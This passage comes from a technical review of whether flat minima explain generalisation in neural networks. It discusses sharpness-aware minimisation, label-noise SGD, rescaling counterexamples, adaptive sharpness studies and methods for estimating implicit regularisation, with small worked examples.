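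Balancing the layers before the model has fitted its data can change the function it reaches, because very unequal layers train in the lazy regime.

### Robustness and compression

The robustness argument for flat minima is that the loss on new data differs slightly from the training loss, so its minimum lies in a slightly different place, and at a flat minimum a small displacement raises the loss only a little. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced SAM, makes this precise by bounding the test loss in terms of the highest training loss near the current weights. But Wen, Li and Ma (2023) point out in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that bounds for general networks typically include other terms, such as the number or size of the weights, so low sharpness alone does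 not make such a bound small.

The two-weight model shows another gap in the argument. If the correct value of uw on new data is 1.1 instead of 1, the test loss is ½(0.1)² = 0.005 at both (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). The curvature is about twice as high at (2, 0.5), but the nearest point with uw = 1.1 is only about 0.048 away, compared with 0.069 from (1, 1). The shorter distance offsets the higher curvature, so flatness would help only if the distance were the same from both solutions.

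According to the compression argument, the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded without raising the loss much, so they can be described briefly, and models with short descriptions tend to overfit less. If both weights must be rounded to the same precision, (2, 0.5) needs a precision twice as fine as (1, 1) does. If each weight can have its own precision, u at (2, 0.5) tolerates twice as much rounding as at (1, 1) and w half as much, so the advantage of (1, 1) disappears. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that the original 1997 paper on flat minima already required a minimum to be equally flat for each weight.

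### Models in which flat solutions are simple

Flatness more clearly helps generalisation in models where it implies a simple function. In sparse regression, a low Hessian trace favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients, and in matrix recovery it favours low-rank solutions. This improves predictions when the true coefficients are sparse or the true matrix is low-rank.

*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a nonlinear network. Its output is φ(θ₁·x) + … + φ(θ_m·x), where φ is the activation function, and only the vectors θⱼ change during training. At zero loss, the trace is proportional to the sum of φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over neurons and examples. For example, with φ(z) = z³ + z, two neurons produce a total output of 4 if both receive z = 1, and the sum of squared slopes is then 32. If one neuron produces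 the whole output and the other produces none, the sum is about 46. The equal split is therefore flatter, and at the lowest trace all the neurons give the same output as one another on any given training example.

Label-noise SGD reaches such a solution from any starting point if the step size η is small enough, in a number of steps proportional to 1/η². The theorem requires φ′ and φ‴ to be positive, which excludes ReLU, and φ must meet a further condition. The training inputs must also be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. In an experiment with more examples than dimensions, the neurons formed a few clusters instead of becoming identical.

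The theorem does not cover test error. A network whose neurons all detect the same feature is a poor choice if the labels depend on two different features. Every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes the component of θⱼ perpendicular to all of them. The network's response to a new input with such a component still depends on the random initial weights.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, bound the test loss for multi-index models, in which the label depends on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of examples n equals the number of input dimensions, and the network has two layers, at least n neurons and no biases. To remove the effect of rescaling, they compare solutions after rescaling each neuron to minimise the trace.

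Solutions predict badly when their incoming weights are nearly at right angles to the directions that matter. For ReLU, the trace of such a solution is at least about √n times the lowest possible, a factor of 100 for 10,000 examples. Its neurons carry almost no information about the labels, so they need large outgoing weights to fit the labels.

The second result is that the flattest solutions predict well if a small network of the same kind can closely approximate the target and the labels have almost no noise. For 10,000 examples and 20,000 neurons, guaranteeing an excess test loss of about 0.01 requires label noise with a standard deviation as low as about 7 × 10⁻⁷, ignoring constants. Label noise here means fixed errors in the data, not noise that the algorithm adds.

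The proof assumes that a flattest solution spreads its outgoing weights evenly over the neurons. That step looks incomplete for ReLU, where the minimised trace is proportional to the sum of the outgoing weights' absolute values. One neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 is then as flat as 100 copies of it with outgoing weights of 0.01 each.

Vardhan and colleagues ran experiments with 100 dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 neurons. They fixed the incoming weights at 25 levels of alignment with the true directions and calculated the flattest outgoing weights for each level. When the labels depended on five directions, flatter solutions had lower test loss for every activation they tried. The flattest solution predicted badly with one direction and ReLU, and also when the target was too complex for a two-layer network to approximate. The experiments tested the geometry of the solutions, not whether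 noisy training would find them.

### Good sharp solutions and bad flat ones

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known objection to flatness as an explanation of generalisation. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by α and dividing the next by α leaves the function unchanged, but divides the Hessian entries for the first layer by α² and multiplies those for the second by α². A suitable α can therefore make the trace and the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In the two-weight model, (100, 0.01) has a trace of about 10,000 and makes the same predictions as (1, 1). Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region is no better, because for a network with one hidden layer that volume is infinite at every minimum.

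Although good solutions can therefore be sharp, bad ones might still have to be, because rescaling can flatten a ReLU network only so far. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) makes this point, noting that the largest eigenvalue is lowest when the two layers' weights are equal. Weights just before a normalisation layer have no such limit, because enlarging them keeps lowering the trace without changing the predictions.

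Wen and colleagues looked directly for flat solutions that predict badly. They used 100 training examples, each a list of 30 numbers that are either 1 or −1, labelled with the product of the first two. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, they prove that every solution with the lowest trace predicts well if the number of examples is slightly more than the input dimension d, ignoring constant factors. A lazy network would need about d² examples.

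Adding biases to the first layer changes the result. The network can now give each training example its own neuron, which outputs zero for every other possible input. No other solution is flatter than this one, yet it fits only the 100 training labels and gets the rest of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs wrong.

The reason is that the trace depends only on how the network responds to the training examples. For one example, let h be the responses of the active neurons, a their outgoing weights and x̃ the input with a 1 appended for the bias. The squared length of the output gradient is

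‖a‖²‖x̃‖² + ‖h‖² ≥ 2‖x̃‖·|a·h| = 2‖x̃‖·|y|

because a·h equals the label y. Here ‖x̃‖ is √31, so with the loss ½(f − y)² the trace cannot go below 2√31, or about 11.1. The memorising network reaches this minimum exactly. So does a network with just four active neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs, which classifies every input correctly. Flatness cannot distinguish between them.

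Wen and colleagues then trained four kinds of network with SAM on one example at a time. In theory, this lowers the trace when the steps are small, as label noise does.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions predict well? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | yes | yes |
| With biases | no | no |
| With simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

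In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but its predictions were far worse and deteriorated further after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, SAM learned the rule almost perfectly, even though equally flat solutions existed that only memorised the training data, so something other than low sharpness must explain why it found one that generalised. The experiments did not use label-noise SGD, which might reach a different solution among the flattest ones.

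Vardhan and colleagues argue that this counterexample depends on its unusual inputs, because every training point must be a corner of the smallest convex shape containing them all. They say this is unlikely for Gaussian inputs when there are as many examples as dimensions. It is actually certain in that case, because there are too few points for one to fall inside the shape formed by the others. For instance, three random points in three dimensions are always the corners of a triangle. The memorising construction therefore still applies to a network with biases.

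They acknowledge another reason their theorems don't cover it. The theorems hold with high probability for any one network chosen independently of the data, but not for all networks at once, and the network that training finds depends on the data.

There are also counterexamples outside neural networks. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems in which flat solutions fail and sharp ones predict perfectly, and in which SAM can also predict poorly. Vardhan and colleagues object that its loss functions are artificial. That limits what the examples imply about practice, but they still disprove the claim that flatter solutions always generalise better.

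### Does removing the effect of rescaling help?

Defenders of flatness can reply that these problems come from measuring it badly. Adaptive sharpness shifts each weight in proportion to its size, so rescaling does not change the measured sharpness. In the two-weight model, the adaptive version of the trace is u²w² + w²u², which equals 2 at every solution.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this reply on several collections of trained networks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that sharpness and test error rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation should be strongly positive if flatter models predict better. The table gives results for worst-case adaptive sharpness.

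| Networks | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of the image model CLIP, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | no useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on altered or unusual images |
| 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds | at most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
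| 200 vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | as low as −0.68 |

A correlation of −0.68 means that the flatter network had the higher test error in 84% of pairs. The BERT models' error rates on one set of tricky sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but sharpness did not predict which models did well.

The ImageNet models had not necessarily fitted their training data, and away from a minimum the measure partly reflects the slope of the loss instead of its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore kept only networks with at most 1% training error for the CIFAR-10 comparison. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalised better. This relation did not hold across groups with different augmentation, and the transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups.

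The step size explains part of this pattern. Larger steps led to lower adaptive sharpness in both the CIFAR-10 networks and CLIP. They also often improve predictions when a ResNet trains from scratch, but fine-tuning CLIP with larger steps damages features it learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter models do worse on unusual images. Sharpness can therefore correlate with test error in either direction without causing it.

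Adaptive sharpness also still depends on the size of the outputs. For example, in a one-weight classifier with logistic loss and an input of 1, raising the weight from 5 to 10 lowers adaptive sharpness about 37-fold without changing any classification. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated their tests with normalised outputs, which removes this effect, and still found no consistent relation between adaptive sharpness and generalisation.

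A sharpness measure can be invariant to so many changes that it no longer measures sharpness. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) divides the Hessian by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. For squared loss at interpolation, the two matrices are equal, so the measure only counts the directions in which the loss curves, regardless of how sharply it curves. The version that the researchers compute in practice is also only approximately invariant.

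Experiments on grokking, in which a network starts to predict well long after it has fitted its training data, provide better evidence for flatness. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes a study that used relative flatness, a measure designed to account for rescaling. Pushing networks away from flat solutions considerably delayed the improvement in their predictions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the flatness themselves. However, a penalty against flat solutions may slow learning in other ways, and a delay does not show that the network could never predict well at a sharp solution.

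Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suggest that sharpness needs to be considered alongside complexity to explain generalisation. An earlier study of more than 10,000 networks combined sharpness and weight norm into a single number and found only modest rank correlations with generalisation, of 0.36 and 0.40. Cheng and colleagues keep sharpness and complexity separate and ask how often a model that is both flatter and less complex than another has a larger gap between test and training loss. With suitable measures, this was rare in most of the settings they tried.

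The size of the perturbation mattered more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. Perturbations large enough to change the loss noticeably often explained the gap much better than curvature at a point, the quantity in the theorems on label noise, but some settings remained unexplained. The method also ignores every pair in which one model is flatter but more complex, so it cannot predict the outcome when flatness and simplicity conflict.

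Cheng and colleagues also distinguish between penalising a quantity during training to improve predictions and using that quantity to predict which trained models are good. For example, weight decay penalises the weight norm and often improves test accuracy, even though rescaling can change the norm without changing any predictions. The weak correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues found therefore do not rule out that lowering sharpness could help a particular network.

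### Different measures can favour different solutions

Noise can lower several quantities, and a solution that is low in one need not be low in the others. For small steps, label noise lowers the Hessian trace. Near the stability limit, it mainly lowers the largest eigenvalue. SGD with finite steps favours low gradient variance, and strong noise can lower the rank.

A diagonal linear network with three inputs shows how much the choice matters. The training set has two examples, with inputs (0.8, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, 1), and both labels are 1. The coefficients (1.25, 0, 0) fit the data with one input, and (0, 1, 1) fit it with two. For balanced weights, the measures are:

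| Coefficients | Hessian trace | Largest eigenvalue | Sum of squared weights | Prediction for the input (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.25, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Of all the exact fits, the first has the smallest trace and the second has the smallest maximum eigenvalue. Either could reasonably be called the flattest, but they make different predictions. The first is correct if one cause produces both labels, and the second is correct if each label has its own cause.

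The solution with the smaller weight norm can also be the sharper one. If the first input is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the one-input solution has coefficients (2.5, 0, 0). It has a lower trace than the two-input solution (0.8 against 2) and a lower largest eigenvalue (0.8 against 1), but its squared weights sum to 5 rather than 4. Label noise would therefore favour the one-input solution, while weight decay would favour the two-input solution.

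Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in 200 diagonal networks trained on a sparse problem. The adaptive trace tracked the ℓ₁ norm of the coefficients and had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. The largest eigenvalue tracked the size of the largest coefficient, and sometimes rose as the trace fell. They conclude that the right measure depends on the data, with the trace suited to problems where the true coefficients are sparse and the largest eigenvalue to problems where the effect is spread evenly over many inputs.

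### Measuring which regulariser is at work

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, offer a way to find out what a training method is lowering. Suppose that training behaves as if it were minimising L + R, where R is an unknown penalty. At the final weights, the gradients of L and R must then cancel:

−∇L = ∇R

The left side can be calculated directly. Researchers choose candidate penalties, calculate their gradients and use regression to find the combination that best matches −∇L. In another version, they use the training path instead of its end point, and look for penalties that explain why the weights depart from the path the loss alone would produce.

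The method recovered known penalties in deep ReLU networks when the penalties were neither very weak nor very strong. It also recovered the effect that theory predicts for stopping linear regression early, and the penalty that finite steps add to full-batch GD, which is η/4 times the squared gradient length. It worked less well with dropout. A penalty on the squared weights explained only a small part of the remaining gradient, and networks retrained with that penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance.

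Rudoler and colleagues show the effect of minibatch noise only in a two-weight illustration, and applying their method to noise would take some care. If a network fits its data exactly, ∇L is zero at the end of training, so the end-point version of the method would give a penalty of zero whatever path training took.

Comparing each noisy step with the full-batch gradient would also miss the drift towards flatter solutions. The noise averages to zero at any given weights, and the drift comes from the full-batch gradient at the weights the noise has displaced, so this comparison would attribute the drift to the loss rather than to the noise. A better test would start many noisy runs from the same zero-loss solution, average their weights after enough steps for the drift to appear, and compare that average with the starting solution, where noiseless training would stay.

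Candidate penalties must also have different gradients for an experiment to distinguish them. In the two-weight model, the Hessian trace and the sum of squared weights are both u² + w², so no experiment on that model could tell them apart. The three-input network is more useful because, with a first input of 0.4, the trace multiplies the squared weights on the first input by 0.16 and the others by 0.5, while the sum of squared weights counts them all equally.

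Even if researchers identified the penalty, they would not yet know whether it improves predictions. They could settle that with the test suggested earlier for ResNet-18, replacing label noise with each candidate penalty in turn. An additional run should lower the trace only by rescaling the layers. Because this rescaling cannot change the network's predictions, the run would show how much of the measured flattening does not affect test error.
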